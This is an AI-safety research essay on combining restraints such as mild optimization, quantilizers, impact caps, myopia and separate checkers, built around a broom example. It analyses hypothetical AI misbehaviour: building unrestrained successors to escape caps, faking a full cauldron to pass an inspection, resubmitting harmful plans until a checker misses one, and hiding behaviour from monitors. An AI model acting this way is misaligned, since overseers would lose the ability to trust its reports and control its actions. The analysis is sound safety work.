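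Arbital proposes the same for mild optimization. Building an AI that optimizes hard shouldn't count as mild, however little effort that takes, but building one as mild as the agent itself might. The proposal also covers optimizers that the agent deliberately lets emerge, inside itself or in its surroundings, because otherwise the agent could allow them whenever that was the easy option.

It is hard to decide what counts as another agent. A thermostat holds a room at one temperature, so it steers part of the world on behalf of whoever installed it. If thermostats don't count, an agent could build up a great deal of steering out of parts that each fall short of being an agent. If they do count, an agent with a strict limit could hardly install a heating system. Arbital suggests that a satisficer would stay mild if it ran only fixed, known procedures and built nothing more complicated than a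 pocket calculator. That would rule out a coding agent, because its job is to write programs.

In his post, Armstrong asks whether a corporation, an employee, or a thousand pieces of code on different computers that occasionally exchange messages would count as a subagent. His best attempt at a definition relied on agents reacting and planning. For example, a meteor heading for Earth should have an enormous effect, so if something turns it aside, an agent is probably present. But an AI that knew this test could build subagents that don't react in the way the test detects.

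In *Tackling the subagent problem* (2016), Armstrong tried grading subagents by how much information they process. In his example, an AI named Clippy knows that there is a paperclip behind one of a hundred doors, and that opening one door seals the rest. Clippy will be asleep when someone announces the right door, so it leaves a robot to act in its place. A robot that picks a door at random succeeds 1% of the time, and a robot that listens to the announcement always succeeds. Armstrong then adds a human guard and describes three robots, each of which needs more information than the one before. The first has a neutron bomb and can kill the guard without looking, the second has a cannon and has to find out where the guard is standing, and the third is unarmed and has to talk its way past.

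He thought the idea would probably fail on its own, and his example suggests one reason. The robot with the bomb processes the least information, so a limit on how much information successors may process would favour the bomb over conversation.

Designers can also try to stop the agent from making any successors by limiting its outputs to a short list or denying it access to its own code. These barriers are external, and the agent's restraint still gives it no reason to respect them.

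### Why a quantilizer is slower to change

A satisficer can choose to become a maximizer as readily as it chooses any other adequate plan. A quantilizer draws at random from the best fraction q of a trusted set of plans, such as those people would choose. If people would almost never choose to build a maximizer, the quantilizer will almost never do so either, unless q is tiny.

Arbital describes a version of the quantilizer that aims for a range of good outcomes, and shows that it acts as if it faced an enemy who can make some outcomes terrible. The enemy can do the most damage with outcomes that would have been very unlikely if the agent had done nothing. If the agent steered everything towards one unlikely outcome, as a maximizer would, the enemy could do great damage, so the agent has a reason to keep its aim broad. Arbital calls this possible progress towards a mild optimizer that is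 also reflectively stable.

*Embedded Agency* is less hopeful, arguing that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve quantilization in its successors. That seems correct for a quantilizer that draws from people's plans, since it rarely builds a maximizer only because people rarely do. If the trusted plans came from AI engineers, who build optimizers as part of their job, this protection would be much weaker. A quantilizer could also turn itself into a maximizer over many decisions, through small and fairly ordinary changes to its own code.

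Arbital lists the search for a better alternative as an open problem. Besides satisficing, it considers "meliorizing", in which an agent keeps its current policy until it finds one with a higher expected score. A meliorizer can approve of another meliorizer, but it might also find that becoming a maximizer scores higher. Demski, in *Understanding Trust*, studies which properties of agents "tile", which roughly means they persist from one version of an agent to the next. He says an AI must have no motive to remove its safeguards, whether by changing itself or by manipulating people. The basic results he sketches are for agents that maximize expected utility, the kind that restraint properties are meant to replace.

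### Would trained restraint last?

The agents discussed so far have rules that somebody wrote down, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares's "surface patch" prediction is about AI systems that learn their behaviour. They accept that training could produce a model that talks and works like a lazy, easily satisfied person and turns down some invitations to build dangerous servants. But they don't expect this laziness, even if it is partly real, to survive as the AI reflects on itself, changes and becomes able to cure cancer.

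The prediction rests on several claims, and they don't all have equal support.

- Laziness doesn't forbid building a hard-working AI. The servant example is a sound argument for this, at least when only the agent's own effort counts.
- A very capable AI would find building one easy. This is plausible but depends on the job, and Yudkowsky and Soares give no estimate.
- Training wouldn't reliably produce the deep kind of laziness that governs all of an AI's planning, including which AIs it builds. They assert this without a test.
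- The reason is their claim that unrestricted pursuit of a goal is simpler and more stable than limited pursuit. They don't set out the research behind it.

The failed designs above give the last claim some support. A maximizer's goal already determines which successors it prefers, whereas a restrained agent needs extra rules about servants, backups and thermostats. But training doesn't necessarily produce the rule that is shortest to write down. Language models first learn from an enormous amount of human writing, in which people usually stop working when the job is done. Moderation might therefore come easily to them, though it would still have to extend to choices about building other AIs.

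Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, criticizes the main argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book about AIs with alien motives. He wrote it shortly before starting a job at Anthropic, and says he speaks only for himself. Although laziness isn't his subject, much of what he says applies to it. He argues that an AI's restraint only has to hold in the situations the AI actually meets, with the abilities it actually has. Image classifiers also work in ways people would find strange, and make mistakes no person would make, yet they cope well enough with many pictures unlike those in their training. So the result won't necessarily be catastrophic just because training fails to produce exactly the intended motive.

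He also discusses successors directly. If developers make an AI very averse to lying in pursuit of some goal, it might build a second AI that lies for it. He regards this as one more kind of misbehaviour to train against. Developers who had stopped an AI from resisting shutdown and copying itself elsewhere could plausibly prevent this too. He has in mind a rule about actions, closer to a person's refusal to lie than to a score. An AI with such a rule would refuse any action that creates an unrestrained AI, even if refusing meant that more such AIs would exist later. Armstrong's argument about satisficers doesn't apply directly to this agent, because it doesn't choose successors by their expected score.

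The rule would still need a definition of an unrestrained AI, so it would have the same problem as the thermostat. Carlsmith admits that an AI pursuing a long-term goal may look for ways around its rules. He also thinks it is hard to decide how much weight to give the rules, because the goal can override a weak rule, while an absolute one can make the AI obsessed with never breaking it. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with strange motives to turn down chances to seize power.

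Carlsmith's optimism is mainly about systems of intermediate ability that could help with safety research, while Yudkowsky and Soares's surface-patch prediction is about superintelligence. Carlsmith has the better case for intermediate systems, because they may have few chances to build a capable successor and people can watch for attempts. For a superintelligence, his reasons amount to hope that good behaviour will carry over, and their prediction remains a serious possibility that nobody has tested.

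*Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024) is an early attempt to measure the problem in language models. It examines whether an AI's good behaviour must be reflectively stable before people can safely hand over useful intellectual work. The study tested models including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for two warning signs: a tendency to step back from a task and reconsider priorities, and shifting preferences. Both increased with scale and capability, though the tests were preliminary and the models are now old. Neither sign is the same as a model removing its own restraint, but the trend is in the direction Yudkowsky and Soares would expect.

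## Using the four together

A restraint that fails by itself may still work when another one covers its weakness. Arbital's article on mild optimization argues this for three features: a search that doesn't push for extremes, a penalty on impact, and a small, clearly achievable task. An AI with all three seems much more likely to "just paint the damn car pink and then stop".

A mild search makes the AI less likely to exploit flaws in its impact measure. Suppose one plan in every thousand is destructive but Mickey's measure wrongly scores it as having zero impact. A broom that searches a million plans for the lowest impact will find about a thousand of these misread plans, and they will look like the best options. A broom that looks at twenty plans and takes an adequate one has only about a 2% chance of coming across a misread plan. In his 2016 list of open problems, Yudkowsky described the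 aim as not trying so hard that the AI seeks out every loophole in a definition of low impact.

The impact penalty helps the mild search in return. A broom that settles for the first adequate plan might open the dam, and the penalty counts against that plan. The small task helps both by giving the broom a point where it can stop. An ordinary plan can keep one cauldron full for one day with a 95% chance of success. If Mickey asked for every cauldron in the country to stay full forever, even the mildest adequate plan would be enormous.

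This is an argument from examples, and nobody has tested the full combination on a capable AI. Arbital's article warns against relying on the combination too heavily. Designers should try to make each part safe by itself, then assume it has a flaw and build the rest to be safe anyway. If they know of a flaw, they should fix it rather than count on another restraint to make up for it.

### A design with limits everywhere

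Yudkowsky's list of principles for a limited AI, announced in *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*, combines the restraints in more detail. The task has limits on space, time, knowledge and effort, and the same limits apply to every small step inside the AI. A step that looks for a strategy ends when it finds one or after five minutes, whichever comes first. A step that needs examples collects ten, not all of them. No part of the AI looks for the best solution, except in small formal problems that its designers specified in advance.

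The list also limits the numbers the AI works with. Scores run from 0 to 1, the impact penalty has a maximum, and the AI doesn't plan around possibilities less likely than about one in a million. A broom built this way wouldn't work endlessly to prevent a one-in-a-trillion disaster. If so remote a possibility still seemed important enough to affect its plan, the broom would report an error.

Other principles support these. The AI should use ordinary methods when they are enough, which counts against making brooms that copy themselves. It should also build an off switch into every machine it makes.

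The list consists of aims rather than algorithms, and Yudkowsky planned to write it in one afternoon. Its main contribution is how the principles fit together, including where they would otherwise clash.

### Where the restraints conflict

Low impact requires the broom to weigh lasting damage, but myopia stops it from looking that far ahead. If Mickey lengthens its horizon, he also gives it a reason to gather resources and guard the cauldron.

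Low impact also conflicts with laziness, because cleaning up takes work. Undoing every other trace of the buckets takes 990 units of effort and removes 0.9 units of impact. A broom that minimized a weighted total of the two would do the extra cleaning only if a unit of impact counted for more than 1,100 units of effort.

Combining laziness and myopia also encourages faked results. Suppose Mickey checks the cauldron by glancing into it at one o'clock. The broom could wedge a board just below the rim and pour a single bucket on top. This takes far less effort than filling the cauldron, so a lazy broom would favour it. The water would leak away by evening, but a broom whose horizon ends at one o'clock has no reason to care. An impact penalty wouldn't help much, since a board and a bucket of water hardly change the workshop.

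### A checker that doesn't steer

Yudkowsky addresses the conflict between low impact and myopia with a separate yes-or-no checker, which judges a plan's effects over the next year. The checker is built differently from the component that looks for plans, and a "yes" only raises a warning.

The checker can look further ahead than the planner, and Yudkowsky would also allow it somewhat more intelligence. This seems reasonable, because a checker that can give only one of two answers has little opportunity to carry out a scheme of its own. The checker still needs some way to recognize a large effect, though a rough measure may be enough to flag one.

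Keeping the checker's answers away from the search matters because any checker makes mistakes. Suppose this one misses 1% of harmful plans, and its mistakes are independent. If the broom submits one harmful plan and stops when the checker objects, the plan gets through 1% of the time. If the broom can keep submitting different harmful plans, the chance that at least one gets through is 63% after a hundred attempts and more than 99% after five hundred. This can happen without the broom intending any deception. Mickey could cause the same problem by telling the broom to try again after every warning.

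Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* similarly suggests that developers may want to avoid training an AI on its monitor's findings, because the AI might learn to hide its bad behaviour instead of giving it up.

MONA, which trains an agent on an overseer's approval, handles the same conflict differently. The foresight comes from the overseer, as Farquhar and colleagues put it, and the overseer's judgment shapes what the agent learns. The two methods could be combined, with an overseer guiding the training and a separate checker whose answers are never used in it.

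### Caps and weighted sums

A designer who wants several restraints at once has to decide how to combine them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early survey of research problems in the field, mentions giving the agent either a preference for small side effects or a limited "budget" of impact. The first leads to a weighted sum, in which success can make up for damage, while the second puts a cap on impact.

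With caps, Mickey might allow the broom at most 20 units of effort and 5 units of impact, and require a 0.95 chance of a full cauldron at day's end. Of the six plans compared earlier, only carrying buckets meets all three conditions.

With a weighted sum, the broom would choose the plan with the highest value of

W × (chance of success at day's end) − effort − impact

where W is the weight on success. The choice then depends on W.

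| W | Buckets | Dam | Self-copying brooms | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 949 | 869 | −50 | buckets |
| 10,000 | 9,589 | 9,599 | 8,949 | dam |
| 100,000 | 95,989 | 96,899 | 98,940 | brooms |

The dam's chance of success is only 0.01 higher than the buckets'. At a weight of 10,000, that difference is worth 100 points, which outweighs the dam's 90 extra points of effort and impact.

Any weight between about 12 and 9,000 selects the buckets, so the weighted sum isn't especially fragile here. But Mickey can calculate that range only because he has figures for every plan. If the broom discovers a new plan, the range may change without his knowing. The capped broom can choose a new destructive plan only if the plan's measured effort and impact are both within the caps.

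Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make a broader case for caps when developers train neural networks to meet a fixed requirement. A penalty sets how much one goal counts against another without fixing the level of either, so developers often have to find the right penalty by trial and error. In one example, where a network had to have at least half its parameters set to zero, finding a penalty that gave an acceptable result took seven rounds of training. A method that works directly with the requirement can reach an acceptable result in one round.

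Sometimes no impact penalty leads to the same choice as an impact cap. Suppose the broom has three plans. One has a 90% chance of success and no impact, another has a 95% chance and an impact of 5, and the last has a 99% chance and an impact of 6. A broom that maximizes its chance of success under an impact cap of 5 chooses the 95% plan. A broom that maximizes W × chance − impact never chooses that plan, whatever the value of W. It chooses the plan with no impact when W is below about 67 and the 99% plan when W is higher.

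Ramirez and colleagues also argue that caps make developers more accountable, because anyone can see that a limit has gone from 5 to 50, while lowering a penalty may look like routine tuning.

Another way to combine the measures is strict priority, where no gain on a lower-ranked aim can make up for a loss on a higher one. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks low impact above the user's task. Its ideal agent always begins with an action of the lowest possible impact, and pursues the task only through whatever choices remain. If only one action has the lowest impact, the task has no influence on that first choice. Under this ranking, Mickey's broom would do nothing. If Mickey instead ranked the 0.95 requirement above impact, the broom would carry the buckets and then spend 990 units of effort removing every other trace. Strict priority therefore brings back the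 pressure towards extremes that mild optimization was meant to remove.

### What caps need in return

Caps only work if their measures are trustworthy. If Mickey's impact measure gave the dam a reading of 4, the dam would pass, just like the buckets. Caps also ignore differences below the limit, so a plan with an impact of 4.9 counts as no worse than one with an impact of 1. Since a maximizer tends to use up whatever its caps allow, the broom also needs a milder rule than maximizing for choosing among the plans that pass.

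There must also be a plan that meets every condition. If Mickey raised the required chance from 0.95 to 0.97, only the dam and the self-copying brooms would be good enough, and both exceed the impact cap. If he instead lowered the impact cap to 0.5, the only adequate plan would be the one that undoes every trace, which far exceeds the effort cap. In either case, the broom would have to stop and report that it couldn't do the job. That is safe, but Mickey might respond by loosening whichever cap seemed least important to him.

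Learning can also be harder. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies agents that pursue several aims in order of priority, with thresholds. An existing method failed completely in two of the paper's experiments, and the proposed replacement was sensitive to one of its settings. The paper also acknowledges that an agent can learn very well from a weighted sum of its aims once someone has found the right weights. Ramirez and colleagues add that a system may meet a requirement on its training data but break it on new data, and that penalties may suit mere preferences better.

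Some evidence suggests that thresholds can work well in language models. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) describes a method that makes a model's answers as helpful as possible while keeping their harmlessness above a set level. On one set of test questions, with GPT-4 as the judge, it beat a leading method of balancing several aims by 22.3% on helpfulness while meeting the threshold. The system is only partly a satisficer, because it still maximizes helpfulness. The test also concerned the content of answers, not an agent's effects on the world.

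### The cost of holding back

Google DeepMind's 2025 paper predicts that satisficers and quantilizers will perform significantly worse because they restrict all of an agent's planning and action, whether or not a particular decision is risky. It therefore concludes that they probably aren't worth the lost performance as a safety measure. The paper has no measurements to support this judgment, and the loss must depend on how accurate the agent's score is. When Carey gave simulated agents misleading scores, the quantilizers did better than the maximizer.

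The paper is more favorable to myopic training with approval, which doesn't hurt performance over short periods. The overseer may also be able to judge steps they couldn't have thought of. For example, a programmer can often see that a software test covers an important case, even if they would never have written that test. But the benefit is hard to demonstrate to an outsider, because the method helps most when it prevents problems nobody would have noticed.

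Developers will feel pressure to loosen any restraint that has an adjustable setting. *Embedded Agency* compares a quantilizer's setting to a knob. Turning it seems to improve performance, but it also raises the risk until the system fails, perhaps suddenly. Effort caps, impact caps and horizons have similar settings.

The commercial objection, that persistent agents earn more, is strongest against laziness. *If Anyone Builds It* adds that companies in a competitive industry won't want an AI that is lazy about keeping users engaged or thinking clearly.

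The objection is probably right about an AI that avoids work, but customers value other kinds of restraint. Someone who pays for a coding agent doesn't want to pay for forty needless steps or lose a file of passwords. Companies therefore have a reason to prevent waste and damage that their customers would notice, but much less reason to prevent harm that falls on other people or appears years later.

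### Failing separately or together

The case for using several restraints depends on whether they fail for different reasons. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, illustrate this with ten safety techniques that each have a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. If the failures always coincide, that chance is 10%, so nine of the techniques add no protection.

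Dung and Mai examined seven techniques, including training on human feedback and debate between AIs. They tentatively concluded that the ones that fit most easily into current training share almost all their weaknesses. Some of these shared weaknesses would also apply to the four restraints, which they didn't examine. Six of the seven techniques could fail because an AI extends what it learned in training to new situations in a dangerous way. If developers trained all four restraints into a model by the same process, one failure of this kind could remove them all. Cost is another shared weakness, because a company that falls behind its competitors might drop all four restraints at once.

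The restraints do fail separately in some cases. An effort limit lets the broom open the dam, while an impact limit stops it. But several things could defeat all four:

- **A bad test of success.** The board below the cauldron's rim takes little effort, changes little, passes Mickey's check and pays off within the hour.
- **A mistake about the world.** If the broom believes that the dam's lever opens a small tap, it will underestimate the impact and see no conflict with any of its limits.
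- **An unrestrained successor.** A helper whose actions don't count as the broom's own can escape every cap.

*Embedded Agency* gives another reason tests might miss such problems. Some of the ways a measure can stop tracking what people care about tend to appear only when an agent optimizes hard. Several restraints could therefore pass their tests on a weak agent and fail together on a stronger one.

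*The solution to alignment is many not one* (2023) argues for many overlapping defences. It accepts that a powerful enough AI might break them all at once, but replies that the AI wouldn't know exactly which defences people had in place. That may be true of outside monitors and security measures, but it is less convincing for restraints built into the agent's own way of choosing, which a capable agent could probably work out from its own behaviour.

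Designers could make the restraints less likely to fail together by putting them in different places. They could build myopia into the training, put the threshold in the rule for choosing plans, and limit effort with hardware that cuts off the computing power. A separate checker could look for lasting impact using its own model of the world. If the broom mistook the dam's lever for a tap, the checker might still recognize the lever. Dung and Mai similarly advise researchers to favour techniques with unusual weaknesses, often even over more reliable techniques that fail in the same way as the rest.

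Suppose there is a 1% chance that a common cause defeats every restraint, and that otherwise each of the four fails independently 10% of the time. The chance that all four fail is then about 1.01%. Adding a fifth such restraint lowers the chance of total failure only to about 1.001%, while halving the chance of the common cause lowers it to about 0.51%.
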